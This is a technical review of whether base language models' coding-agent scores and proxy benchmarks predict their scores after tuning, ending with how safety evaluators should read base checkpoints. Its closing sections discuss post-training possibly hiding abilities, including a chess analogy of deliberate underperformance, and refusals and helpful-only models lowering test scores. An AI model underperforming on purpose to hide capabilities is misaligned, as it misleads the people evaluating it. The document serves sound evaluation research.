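The evidence on step limits comes from smaller tasks. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and then varied the number of turns it could take. With all ten turns, training raised pass@8 from 48.3% to 59.0% on a coding test and from 33.5% to 46.0% on a database query test. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the original on the coding test (29.2% against 34.0%) and the same on the database test (23.1%).

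A limit of two or three turns is far tighter than any in the SWE-bench tests, so these results indicate the direction of the effect but not its size on SWE-bench. The Tencent harness stopped base models after 30 steps, while the tests of tuned models in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) allowed up to 200 turns. If Tencent's tests of released models also had a short limit, that could explain part of the 19.8-point gap between the released Qwen model's two scores.

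Yu and colleagues' gap of 49.0 points has the opposite biases. They gave the base model only the task statement to start from, and compared its score with a published one from another harness. The gap is a fair measure of how far a careless test of a base model can fall below the best published score, but it overstates what tuning alone contributes.

### How much tuning?

Qin and colleagues kept their tuning light on purpose, because they wanted a controlled comparison rather than a high score. Yu and colleagues tuned much more heavily. They trained three base models on the same internal data for 1,000 steps, or 16.8 billion tokens, and then tested all three in the same harness:

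| Model | Base, from the task statement | After fine-tuning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 61.2% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.0% | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.0% | 28.5% | 38.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples, brought the first two models to 88% of their released scores and the third to 73%. All three used the same recipe, without the reinforcement learning that usually follows. The remaining gap of 7 to 10 points may come from reinforcement learning, data better suited to each model, or the harnesses used to measure the public scores.

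How much fine-tuning data a checkpoint needs depends on its earlier training. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) fine-tuned several versions of one model on increasing numbers of agent runs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The base version reached its best pass@1 with about 400 million tokens. Another version had already been trained to repair code by following fixed steps instead of choosing its own, and then trained further on that task with reinforcement learning. It reached the same score with about 8 million tokens.

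A small amount of tuning can also do harm. One of the intermediate checkpoints, which had learned to reason at length but had not yet had reinforcement learning, got significantly worse when the developers tuned it on 200 agent runs. An evaluator who stopped at 200 runs would have underestimated it. With so few runs, the result depends on how quickly a checkpoint adapts to agent work as well as on what it can eventually do.

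With a very large budget, tuning becomes ordinary training. NVIDIA's 16.8 billion tokens count as fine-tuning, but Jiang and colleagues used a similar amount, 20.3 billion, for what they called mid-training. Both can teach a model things it did not know, so the source of the data matters too. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* compares models after fine-tuning on about 430,000 agent runs, most of them from GLM-5.2. A model that imitates so many runs by a capable agent may pick up that agent's knowledge of how to repair code, as well as its habits.

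An evaluator should count such learning when estimating what a developer could make from a checkpoint, but not when measuring what pretraining had already put into the weights. That measurement requires a recipe that teaches the format and working habits while revealing as little as possible about the tasks. No published recipe does this cleanly, so a gap between scores before and after tuning means little unless the evaluator also states the number of tokens and who wrote the examples.

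### Where low base scores mislead most

Light tuning had very different effects on the four models Qin and colleagues tried it on. The table also includes their results for MiMo-V2.5, and Yu and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the released version of Gemma 4.

| Model | Base | Tuned on 70,000 examples | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% | – |
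| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 49.40% or 69.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | – | 74.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% (no prefix) | – | 80.6% |

The two weakest models in the light-tuning test gained about 12 points each, and the two strongest gained about 3. Strong models have less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because the odds of solving a task (successes divided by failures) tripled for the weak models and rose by only about 15% for the strong ones. The Qwen3.5 models had probably seen more agent runs in pretraining, so they had less to learn from light tuning about how to behave.

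Even a tuned score can be far below a checkpoint's potential. Gemma 4 solved 18.70% of the tasks after light tuning, more than two and a half times its base score but only about a third of what its released version solves.

A base score of zero doesn't show how much higher the tuned model will score. The base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Nano both solved nothing from the task statement, but their released versions solve 80.6% and 38.8%. The zero is least informative when a model fails at the very start of the task, as DeepSeek seems to, because later skills such as writing patches then can't affect the score. Giving such a model a prefix or a demonstration reveals far more about it than repeating the same prompt.

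Good base scores don't determine the size of the gap either. The MiMo base model led the larger Qwen3.5 base model by 3.5 points in SWE-agent, but MiMo's lead was 24.6 points in Tencent's tests of the released versions. Xiaomi's post-training may have been better for this kind of work, or the original harness may have suited MiMo better. Another possible reason is that the MiMo base model had one habit that hurt its score but was easy to correct.

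### Format, habits and new ability

Tuning can raise a score by teaching a model to write valid calls, by changing how it works through a task, or by teaching it to solve problems it could not solve before. The run records from the Tencent tests help separate these effects, although the base and released models ran in different harnesses.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, released |
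|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Left an empty patch | 22.63% | 13.04% | 34.67% | 1.60% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.57% | 52.17% | 26.81% | 89.02% |
| Changed exactly the files in the official fix | 44.92% | 61.05% | 57.42% | 72.09% |

Format probably accounts for little of the gap here, because Qin and colleagues had adapted the harness to base models. In other harnesses, format can account for most of the gap. Testing Qwen's base model in JSON would have widened the gap by almost 29 points, and an evaluator could recover all those points by rewriting the prompt.

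Between the base and released versions of MiMo, the share of runs with a non-empty patch rose by a factor of 1.51, and the share of those patches that were correct rose by a factor of 1.30. For Qwen, the factors were 1.12 and 1.28. Patch accuracy therefore rose by almost the same proportion in both models. MiMo's gap is larger mainly because its base model often wrote no patch, while its released version almost always writes one.

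Writing a patch instead of searching until the steps run out is mostly a matter of habit, though it probably takes some skill too, since a model may keep searching because it hasn't understood the bug. The accuracy factor may understate the improvement, because the released models also write patches for tasks on which the base models wrote none, and those tasks are likely to be harder. But more accurate patches don't necessarily show a new ability to write code. Both released models were about twice as likely as their base versions to make a valid new edit after a failed test, and a second try can correct a wrong patch even if the model's first attempts are no better than the base model's.

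Zhu and colleagues tested this distinction directly on the smaller Qwen3-4B. They put the original and trained models in identical positions partway through a task and scored the next action. On the coding test, the trained model did better in only 46.8% of these positions. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before each position, the trained model chose the better action 67.3% of the time and finished 38.5% of the tasks, against 22.9% for the original. During training, the score for whole runs rose while the average quality of single steps fell slightly. Most of the model's gain came from recovering better from errors, which fits the doubled rate of new edits in the Tencent table.

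After tuning, the models explicitly submitted their work much more often, especially MiMo. This probably contributed little to these scores, because the Tencent harness evidently graded unsubmitted work too. In a harness that graded only submitted work, learning to submit could have accounted for one of the largest parts of the gap.

The last row of the table is the best candidate for evidence of new ability. Both released models were about 15 points more likely to change exactly the files the official fix changes. Finding the right files requires understanding the bug, though more patient searching would also help. Averages like these can't show whether tuning let a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before or just made it more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

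### Can repeated attempts predict the gain?

If tuning only makes a model more consistent, an evaluator could estimate the result without tuning anything, by giving the base model many attempts. Suppose the base model solves a task in 1% of attempts. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%.

Tuning might raise a model's single-attempt success rate from 1% to 90%. The base model's pass@256 would have revealed this potential before tuning.

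Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this reasoning to models trained with rewards from an automatic check, such as a correct answer or passing tests. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. They conclude that this training makes existing solutions more likely and loses some of the rarer ones. They use the base model's pass@256 as a stand-in for the most that such training could achieve, and report that all six training methods they compared fell well short of it.

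The base models were given no examples. They often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but with enough attempts, some answers were both well formatted and correct. Repeated sampling can therefore compensate for format errors too, as long as the task requires only a single answer.

One objection is that a correct answer may be a lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models frequently reach correct maths answers through flawed reasoning, and proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand on 25 hard questions that their base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Both findings can be true, since a model may guess the answer in many attempts and still reason correctly in one. The objection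 matters less for software repairs, because a guess is unlikely to pass a project's tests.

A more serious problem for agents is that long tasks can make success too rare to observe. Suppose a repair takes 20 decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. Its chance of success is about 1 in 27,000, so even its pass@256 is about 1%. If tuning raises the accuracy of each decision to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of single attempts. The base model usually made each decision correctly, but an evaluator would almost never have seen it get all 20 right in one run.

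Yue and colleagues left open whether training on tasks with many turns would have a different effect, and two later studies suggest that it does. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required one search to find out what to search for next. The original model solved 77 of the questions at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, although its success rate with a single attempt fell from 36.3% to 33.5%.

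That difference is too small to be conclusive. The trained model solved five questions that the original model didn't and failed one that the original solved, and chance alone would split six questions at least that unevenly about a fifth of the time. The original model may also have been able to solve those five questions. If it answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies that the model already had.

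Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. They fine-tuned another copy of the model on expert runs for the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 of the test questions. The copy trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, while the fine-tuned copy solved one that the other missed. The fine-tuned copy also varied its searches much less, averaging about 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the original model. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can thus hide abilities that the untuned model sometimes showed.

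Both studies of agents started from models that had already gone through post-training, although the papers call them base models. A true base model still has to learn the format and working habits, so tuning should take it further past its own pass@k. This fits the SWE-bench results, where tuning took two base models past their own pass@8. Gemma 4's base model solved 23.0% of the tasks in eight attempts. After light tuning, it solved 31.6% in three, without the prefix that had helped the base model. Qwen3-30B-A3B improved in the same way, from 24.2% in eight attempts to 31.8% in three.

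More attempts would raise that floor slowly. MiMo's base model solved 59.4% of the tasks in eight attempts, while its released version solves 74.0% in one. The base model's score rose by 8.8 points from one attempt to two, 7.3 from two to four, and 5.6 from four to eight. If each further doubling added about three quarters of the previous gain, the base model would need roughly 256 attempts per task to come close to 74%. That would take 128,000 runs, 32 times as many as Qin and colleagues made with each model.

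## Can tuned performance be predicted without running the base model as an agent?

Sampling a base model hundreds of times on every task takes too much compute to repeat for each checkpoint. A proxy test takes less compute because it only scores the base model on pieces of successful runs by tuned agents. The base model doesn't have to start a run, keep to a format for thirty turns or decide when to submit. Post-training teaches those habits, so the test may be able to predict the tuned score without measuring them.

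To check a proxy, researchers score a group of base models with it and compare the ranking with that of the tuned versions. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With ten models, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.988, and moving a single model four places lowers it to 0.879.

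### Questions made from successful runs

For APTBench, Qin and colleagues turned successful runs into about 6,000 questions, 3,727 of them on software and the rest on web research. To make a planning question about a bug, they took the record of a run up to some step and used the agent's next thought as the correct answer. The wrong answers were thoughts from later in the same run. One of their samples has these options, paraphrased here without the record that comes before them:

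```
(A) Run the reproduction script again to see if the bug is gone.
(B) Correct estimate_type so that it returns the right integers.
(C) Check whether the changes affect any other tests.
```

The official answer is A. The prompt opens with three solved examples and ends with an open bracket, so a base model only has to continue with a letter. The sample also shows a weakness of the method, because the agent did check other tests later in the run, and a sensible programmer might have done so straight away.

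Other questions require the model to write the next command exactly as recorded. In one, the agent has just installed two Python packages, and the correct answer is to install a third, `requests`. The plan in the prompt mentions only "required dependencies", but a model that installed a different package would get no credit. Scores on such questions can also be very low for reasons that have little to do with skill. On commands for fixing bugs, GLM-4.5's base model scored 0.00%, while the much smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%.

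### The audit

Yu and colleagues at NVIDIA used an automated review that could inspect the repository and run code to check 1,682 of the software questions for official answers that were wrong or weren't the only correct answer. The review marked 727 questions (43.2%) as invalid. The table shows these results alongside the rank correlation between ten base models' scores on each group and their tuned versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

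| Type of question | Questions | Invalid | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch that fixes the bug | 232 | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Choose the next step | 243 | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choose the test that reproduces the bug | 1,060 | 42.5% | 0.316 |
| Choose the remedy for a set-up error | 147 | 90.5% | 0.770 |

In one planning question, options A and C were the same sentence, but only A counted as correct. Another question asked how a dataset had been processed, and the official answer was to reinstall a software package. The exact percentage is uncertain because NVIDIA's team was presenting a rival test and an automated review can make mistakes, but any reader can see errors like these.

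APTBench's averages still tracked the tuned scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.879 for the software questions and 0.903 for the research questions. The errors in the set-up questions suggest why. The audit judged 133 of the 147 set-up questions invalid, but Kimi K2's base model chose the official answer to 126 of the 147, including at least 112 of the invalid ones. Qin and colleagues had made the wrong options by removing, adding or reordering steps in the official answer, so a strong model can probably recognise the intact plan even if it doesn't answer the question.

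The score therefore measures something correlated with agent ability, but that may not be skill at handling errors. Questions about web research predicted software scores at least as well as questions about software did, which also suggests that both halves largely measure a model's general strength.

### Finding the step that fixes the bug

To avoid disputed answers, Yu and colleagues let a task's own tests decide what is correct. They collected successful runs by three strong tuned models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. For each run, they replay the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the repository and find the first change to the code after which the tests pass. They call this the decisive step:

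T* = min{T ∈ C : V(P≤T) = 1}.

C is the set of steps that change the code, P≤T is the combined patch after step T, and V is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An invented run on the `slugify` bug might look like this:

```
Step 1   read slug.py                      no change to the code
Step 2   replace \s with \s\s              tests fail
Step 3   replace \s\s with \s+             tests pass
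Step 4   add a comment                     tests pass
```

Step 3 is decisive. The earlier steps may have helped, but no test can show that they were right, and a good agent could have worked differently. Step 4 is unrelated to the bug.

Running a project's tests is the slow part, so the software uses a binary search. It tests a change near the middle of the run, then continues in the half that must contain the first success. This assumes that once the tests pass, they keep passing. If an agent fixed the bug, broke the code again and then repaired it, the search could pick the later repair.

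### Bits per byte

The cheapest of NVIDIA's three measures is the probability that a base model gives to the recorded decisive action. If S is the set of tokens in the action and |B| is its length in bytes, then

BPB = −(1 / |B|) × Σ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁), summed over all j in S.

BPB stands for bits per byte, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable, because one tokenizer may split a command into ten tokens and another into fifteen.

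Small differences in BPB correspond to large differences in the probability a model assigns to a whole action. On runs from SWE-Pro, another coding benchmark, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 0.092 and Nemotron-3-Nano's base model scored 0.149. At those rates, Qwen assigns a 200-byte action a probability of about 1 in 350,000, and Nemotron assigns it about 1 in 930 million.

In each action, the agent's command sits inside a JSON wrapper with keys such as `type`, `function` and `arguments`, and a model may predict the command well but the wrapper poorly. Suppose a command takes 100 bytes and its wrapper 60, and two models both need 10 bits for the command, but one needs 3 bits for the wrapper and the other needs 30. They score 0.08 and 0.25 bits per byte with the wrapper included, but both score 0.10 on the command alone.

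Yu and colleagues therefore keep the wrapper in the text that the model reads but exclude it from the score, which still counts the agent's thoughts, the tool's name and the arguments. A forecast should not depend much on the wrapper, because light tuning can teach it. Masking it improved the rank correlation on all three of their sets of runs, most of all on SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that the gain was largest there because decisive steps often come early, before the model has seen many tool calls in the record. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that base models pick up a format from earlier steps.

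On runs from DeepSWE, scoring only the decisive step instead of all steps also raised the correlation from 0.915 to 0.964. This corrected the order of two pairs of models, placing DeepSeek-V4-Flash above Nemotron-3-Ultra and Kimi K2 above Qwen. The result is encouraging, but with only ten models it doesn't prove that the decisive step is special.

### Choosing among tested patches

Changing one character can break a working patch while hardly affecting its BPB. Yu and colleagues therefore also give the base model a choice of four actions, in an evaluation they call Patch MCQ. One is the recorded decisive action. The other three are tuned models' attempts at the same step, all of which failed the tests when the researchers applied them.

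The base model may write up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The evaluator then reads the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D. Models often favour a letter regardless of the action it labels, so the researchers show each question four times, with each action appearing once under each letter, and average the probabilities. They also balanced the questions so that always picking the longest action would score exactly 25%, the same as guessing.

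On 756 questions from DeepSWE, the ten models scored between 28.7% and 50.8%. Each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, which is larger than the gap between some adjacent models in the ranking.

When the researchers scored each of the four actions separately and chose the one with the lowest BPB, every model's accuracy on these questions fell to between 26% and 29%, barely above chance. BPB therefore ranks whole models very well but is a poor way to distinguish a working fix from one that is nearly right. A low average BPB is probably a sign that the model predicts competent agents' text well in general, and only weak evidence that it knows which patch is right.

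### Continuing from the decisive step

The remaining measure, prefix pass@K, uses the setup described earlier, in which the base model takes over a recorded run just before the decisive step and has three steps to finish the task. An attempt succeeds if its patch passes the tests, even if the patch looks nothing like the recorded one. Prefix pass@K is the share of starting points from which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

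On 120 DeepSWE tasks with 32 attempts each, scores ranged from 2.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano to 45.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each run is short, but this measure takes 3,840 runs per model, so it uses by far the most compute of the three.

More attempts don't always improve the prediction. On runs from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation with tuned scores was 0.988 with 8 or 16 attempts but 0.906 with 32. With 32 attempts, the best models passed from more than four fifths of the starting points, and Nemotron-3-Ultra had caught up with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A proxy needs tasks hard enough that models of different ability still get different scores.

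### How the rankings compare

The table shows how well several tests of the same ten base models match the ranking of their tuned versions. NVIDIA's measures use runs from DeepSWE, so the tasks differ from those in the benchmarks they predict.

| Test of the base model | Tuned SWE-bench Verified | Tuned Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte on the decisive action | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Prefix pass@32 | 0.951 | 0.930 |
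| APTBench, research questions | 0.903 | – |
| APTBench, software questions | 0.879 | – |
| Patch MCQ | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| RepoBench (complete code using other files) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval (predict a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| HumanEval (write a short function) | −0.394 | −0.571 |

HumanEval is clearly no use for choosing among these models. Yu and colleagues think scores on such tests are too close together to rank models whose tuned versions are more than 40 points apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because RepoBench still reaches 0.830 even though its scores span less than 10 points. RepoBench also requires a model to use several files at once, as an agent must.

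Despite its invalid questions, APTBench predicted tuned performance slightly better than Patch MCQ. With questions from SWE-bench Verified, Patch MCQ reached 0.903, which only equals the result for APTBench's research half. So far, verified options let an evaluator know what a right answer means, but they have not produced a better forecast.

The ranking of tuned models depends on the kind of task. Kimi K2's tuned version ranks fourth of the ten models on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench, so no single ranking of base models could match both. The measure that requires the model to act transferred best to command-line tasks.

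### The coverage principle

Yu and colleagues justify their measures with what Fan Chen and colleagues call the coverage principle. It holds that a strong base model already gives a good deal of probability to high-quality responses, even if its usual response is poor. This could matter because reinforcement learning builds on the model's own successful attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will produce successes to reinforce during training, but one that succeeds once in a billion probably won't produce any.

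Prefix pass@K fits this argument well because any successful attempt counts. BPB fits less well because it measures the probability of one particular text. By the calculation above, Qwen would write a given 200-byte action about once in 350,000 attempts. Yet it fixed the bug within 32 attempts from 46.9% of the SWE-Pro starting points, because many different texts can repair the same bug. A base model with an unusual style could therefore have excellent coverage and a poor BPB.

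Coverage can also grow during post-training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that raised both a coding model's average score and its best score among several attempts. If training had only increased the frequency of solutions the model could already find, the average would have risen but the best score would have changed little. A base model's coverage is therefore a reasonable guide to where training will start, but training can extend it.

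### Likelihood, flawed answers and cheap benchmarks

Cursor also used likelihood when it chose Kimi K2.5 as the model on which to build Composer 2. The company compared candidates' perplexity on its own internal code, along with their coding knowledge, ability to keep track of a program's state, and running costs. Perplexity is another way to express the average improbability of each token, and lower is better. Testing on private code helps because other developers' models are unlikely to have trained on it.

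Cursor then tested whether likelihood predicts reinforcement learning results. It gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, fine-tuned each version on a small dataset, and trained all three in the same way with reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss after fine-tuning earned more reward. Only the pretraining differed, so this is the kind of controlled comparison developers need. But the test covered only three versions of one model, and Cursor measured the loss after fine-tuning, not before it.

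*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea outside agent work. Its test, RuDE, has a base model choose between two answers to a task in medicine, law or finance, writing, or following complex instructions. One answer meets every item on a checklist, while the other is about as long but is written to break one to five of them. Across 16 base models, the share of correct choices had a linear correlation above 0.90 with the tuned versions' scores on the matching benchmarks.

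The researchers also trained three of the models with reinforcement learning on medical questions. Qwen3-4B finished ahead of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as RuDE had predicted. However, Qwen2.5-7B had averaged only 41.4% on RuDE, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It may have been biased toward the flawed answers, or the researchers may have counted unreadable replies as wrong, in which case the score partly measures whether the model replied in a readable format.

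A third approach is to look for cheap questions that happen to predict agent scores. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks on subjects such as maths, coding and planning. They keep about 100 whose results best match a given agent benchmark, then fit a weighted sum,

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_C x_C,

where xᵢ is a model's score on question i, C is the number of questions and ŷ is its predicted agent score. They tested this on 14 models by leaving out one at a time and predicting its score from the others. The average error was under 4 points, and the method put about 85% of pairs in the right order at less than 1% of the cost of a full agent test.

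Unlike the other proxies, PACE predicts an actual score rather than a rank. But the same model answers the questions that are cheap to run and is then scored as the agent, so PACE replaces an expensive test of a finished model. To forecast the effect of tuning, Song and colleagues would have to fit PACE's weights to data that pairs a base model's answers with its tuned version's agent score. Such data is scarce because few developers release both versions.

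### What ten models can establish

Yu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and advise readers to treat their correlations as indicative. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99 for the highest, 0.964, and 0.32 to 0.97 for RepoBench's 0.830. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because three of the ten models are Nemotrons and two are DeepSeeks, and models from the same developer tend to be similar. The evidence is strong that these measures beat HumanEval, but weak on which of them is best or whether any is much better than RepoBench.

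Each developer also tuned its own model differently. If companies with good base models are also good at post-training, a proxy can appear to predict the effect of tuning when it partly reflects which company made the model. The three models that NVIDIA fine-tuned with a single recipe are a fairer test. All three measures ranked them correctly using runs from SWE-Pro or SWE-bench Verified, but BPB and Patch MCQ each got one of the three pairs wrong using runs from DeepSWE, which had given the 0.964.

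A correct ranking also doesn't show how well a model will score after tuning, because that depends on the post-training too. The same Qwen weights scored 61.2% after NVIDIA's fine-tuning and 69.2% after Qwen's own post-training. An evaluator could fit a straight line to the ten models' BPB and tuned scores, and since the linear correlation is 0.965, the line would typically miss those ten scores by about 3 points. But the line would only reflect the post-training of 2026. A better recipe next year would raise the whole line without changing any base model's BPB.

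The line would also have to be refitted for each benchmark. Gemma 4's tuned version scores 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of task in nine programming languages. NVIDIA's measures still ranked the ten models well on the multilingual version (0.927 to 0.976), but the linear correlations fell to between 0.82 and 0.85.

Training data could also make a proxy misleading. If a developer adds many runs by strong agents to the pretraining data, the model will predict such text better and its BPB will fall. That drop may mean the model has become a better agent, or only that it has learned how those agents write. Memorization is another risk with public tasks. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce official fixes from memory. DeepSWE's tasks are original, so it is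 a safer source of runs for now.

### Forecasts and actual runs

The alternative is to run the base models as agents and assume that tuning will preserve their order. Qin and colleagues found that it did for the four models they tuned lightly with one recipe, a result that would occur by chance only once in 24 times. The test shows only that Gemma 4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed below Qwen3.5-9B, which stayed below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The order of the weakest two is poor evidence because they were just 0.26 points apart before tuning and changed places when the harness was OpenHands instead of SWE-agent.

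In NVIDIA's runs from the task statement, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came first of six, although its released version is fourth. This seems to show the opposite, but Qwen also came first among the three of those models that NVIDIA later fine-tuned with a single recipe. Its base score ranked it too high only against the much larger DeepSeek models and Nemotron-3-Ultra, which couldn't get started without help. A short prefix, like the one in the Tencent tests, might have corrected the order.

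Running the base model as an agent also shows a developer in the middle of a training run how the model behaves. BPB on a recorded edit would not reveal the MiMo-V2.5 base model's habit of searching without editing, because the model is given the recorded steps leading up to the edit.

Missing such failures may make a test more useful for forecasting. MiMo's base model searches endlessly, but its released version almost always writes a patch, so a test that penalized the searching would have underestimated the released version. Only two base models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Gemma 4, have gone through both the Tencent runs and NVIDIA's three measures. Qwen does better than Gemma on all of them, and its released version also does better on SWE-bench Verified, according to scores NVIDIA cites.

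## What can a safety evaluator conclude from a base checkpoint's score?

A safety evaluator wants to know whether someone could turn a checkpoint into a dangerous model. A high base score can show that this is possible, but the evaluator can almost never rule it out from a low score.

### Successes and failures

A success is strong evidence of an ability, because a model without it would rarely succeed. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a base model may have it and still fail for lack of the right format or enough persistence. When NVIDIA tested six base models starting from the task statement, five solved nothing, although the released versions of all six solve at least 38.8% of the same tasks.

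Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new checkpoint would be dangerous after tuning. The evaluator expects such a checkpoint to score zero before tuning five times out of six, as in NVIDIA's test, and a harmless one to score zero every time. After a score of zero, the estimate should fall only to

(0.5 × 5/6) / (0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 45%.

A score of zero is more informative when the harness is better. None of the six models in Tencent's tests scored zero. If only one in ten dangerous checkpoints would score zero in a harness like Tencent's, a zero would lower the estimated probability that the checkpoint is dangerous to 9%.

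Successes need checking too, since the model may have memorised the solution. In its example guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities, METR (2024) recommends excluding a high-scoring task only after collecting specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotes from an existing solution. This is sensible because wrongly excluding a success could hide a real ability.

A reference prefix may also account for part of the score, so the evaluator should rerun the solved tasks without it, or with a demonstration from an unrelated task. If the checkpoint still succeeds, the prefix doesn't explain the result.

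### A score of 7% and a threshold of 20%

Suppose a hypothetical checkpoint solves 7% of the tasks in a test of a dangerous ability, and its developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 20%. With 100 tasks and eight runs of each, the standard error is at most about 2.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 7% and 20%, though tuning easily could.

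The table applies gaps measured on SWE-bench Verified to this checkpoint. One column adds the same number of percentage points, and the other multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

| Assumed effect of tuning | Adding points | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% |
| Light tuning, as for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10% | 8% |
| Light tuning, as for Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19% | 19% |
| Full post-training, as for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in Tencent's tests | 22% | 12% |
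| Full post-training, as for MiMo-V2.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Full post-training, as for Gemma 4 | 52% | 52% |

The forecasts range from 7% to 52%. In the fourth row, the verdict depends on which calculation is used, and there is no good reason to prefer either. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4 are the closest matches because their base scores were also about 7%. Light tuning raised both to just under 20%, but Gemma 4's full post-training raised it much further. All these gaps were measured on software repair, so they may be too large or too small for another ability.

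The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Before any tuning, the same two models solved 24.2% and 23.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If the threshold counted tasks solved within eight attempts, both would already have crossed it. Counting this way might be right if a malicious user could try repeatedly and recognise a success.

If the checkpoint scores 7%, the evaluator should tune it lightly and test it again before deciding whether to raise the alarm or clear it. It might then score 19%. On a test the size of SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task, the standard error would be 1 to 2 points, so 19% would be too close to the threshold to count as below it.

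Even when the tuned score is clearly lower, the evaluator needs a safety margin. METR recommends one to cover later improvements by the developer or by outsiders who steal the weights. For a checkpoint from the middle of a training run, the margin also has to cover the remaining training. The Tencent model's score rose from 10.15% to 27.30% during a single stage, so an evaluator who tested it only at the start of that stage would have missed any threshold it crossed later in the stage.

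### The debate over testing base models

In 2024, safety researchers debated online whether evaluators should test base models as well as post-trained ones, prompted by a concern that Google DeepMind was testing only post-trained models for dangerous capabilities. Post-training might teach a model not to display an ability without removing it. One participant imagined a chess program rewarded for putting up a good fight but punished for winning. Its results would look poor, although it would need great skill to lose convincingly. If post-training could have a similar effect on a language model, testing the base model too would be a sensible precaution.

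Evidence from 2026 gives more support to the concern that post-training can hide an ability from an ordinary test than to the remedy of testing the base model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals tended to lower scores on some tests of dangerous knowledge. But testing the base model reveals an ability only if the base model can use it in the test, and on long tasks it often can't.

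Critics replied that developers want their models to be good at software and agent work, so post-training brings out these abilities. They expected base models to do worse on long, open-ended tasks even with substantial prompting. They thought a little fine-tuning would probably remove refusals where those were a problem. They proposed instead testing a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to perform as well as possible without safety restrictions.

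This reply has held up well for agent tasks. Every released model in the SWE-bench comparisons above outscored its base version, usually by a wide margin. However, with careful prompting, the best base models now repair over a third of the bugs, which is more than the critics seem to have expected. Helpful-only models are imperfect too. Anthropic found that its own still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks, though the company didn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

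Testing a helpful-only version of a checkpoint also requires someone to train it first, which takes time in the middle of a run. The participant who wanted to test base models accepted that a helpful-only model would score higher, possibly much higher, but worried about creating such a model at all.

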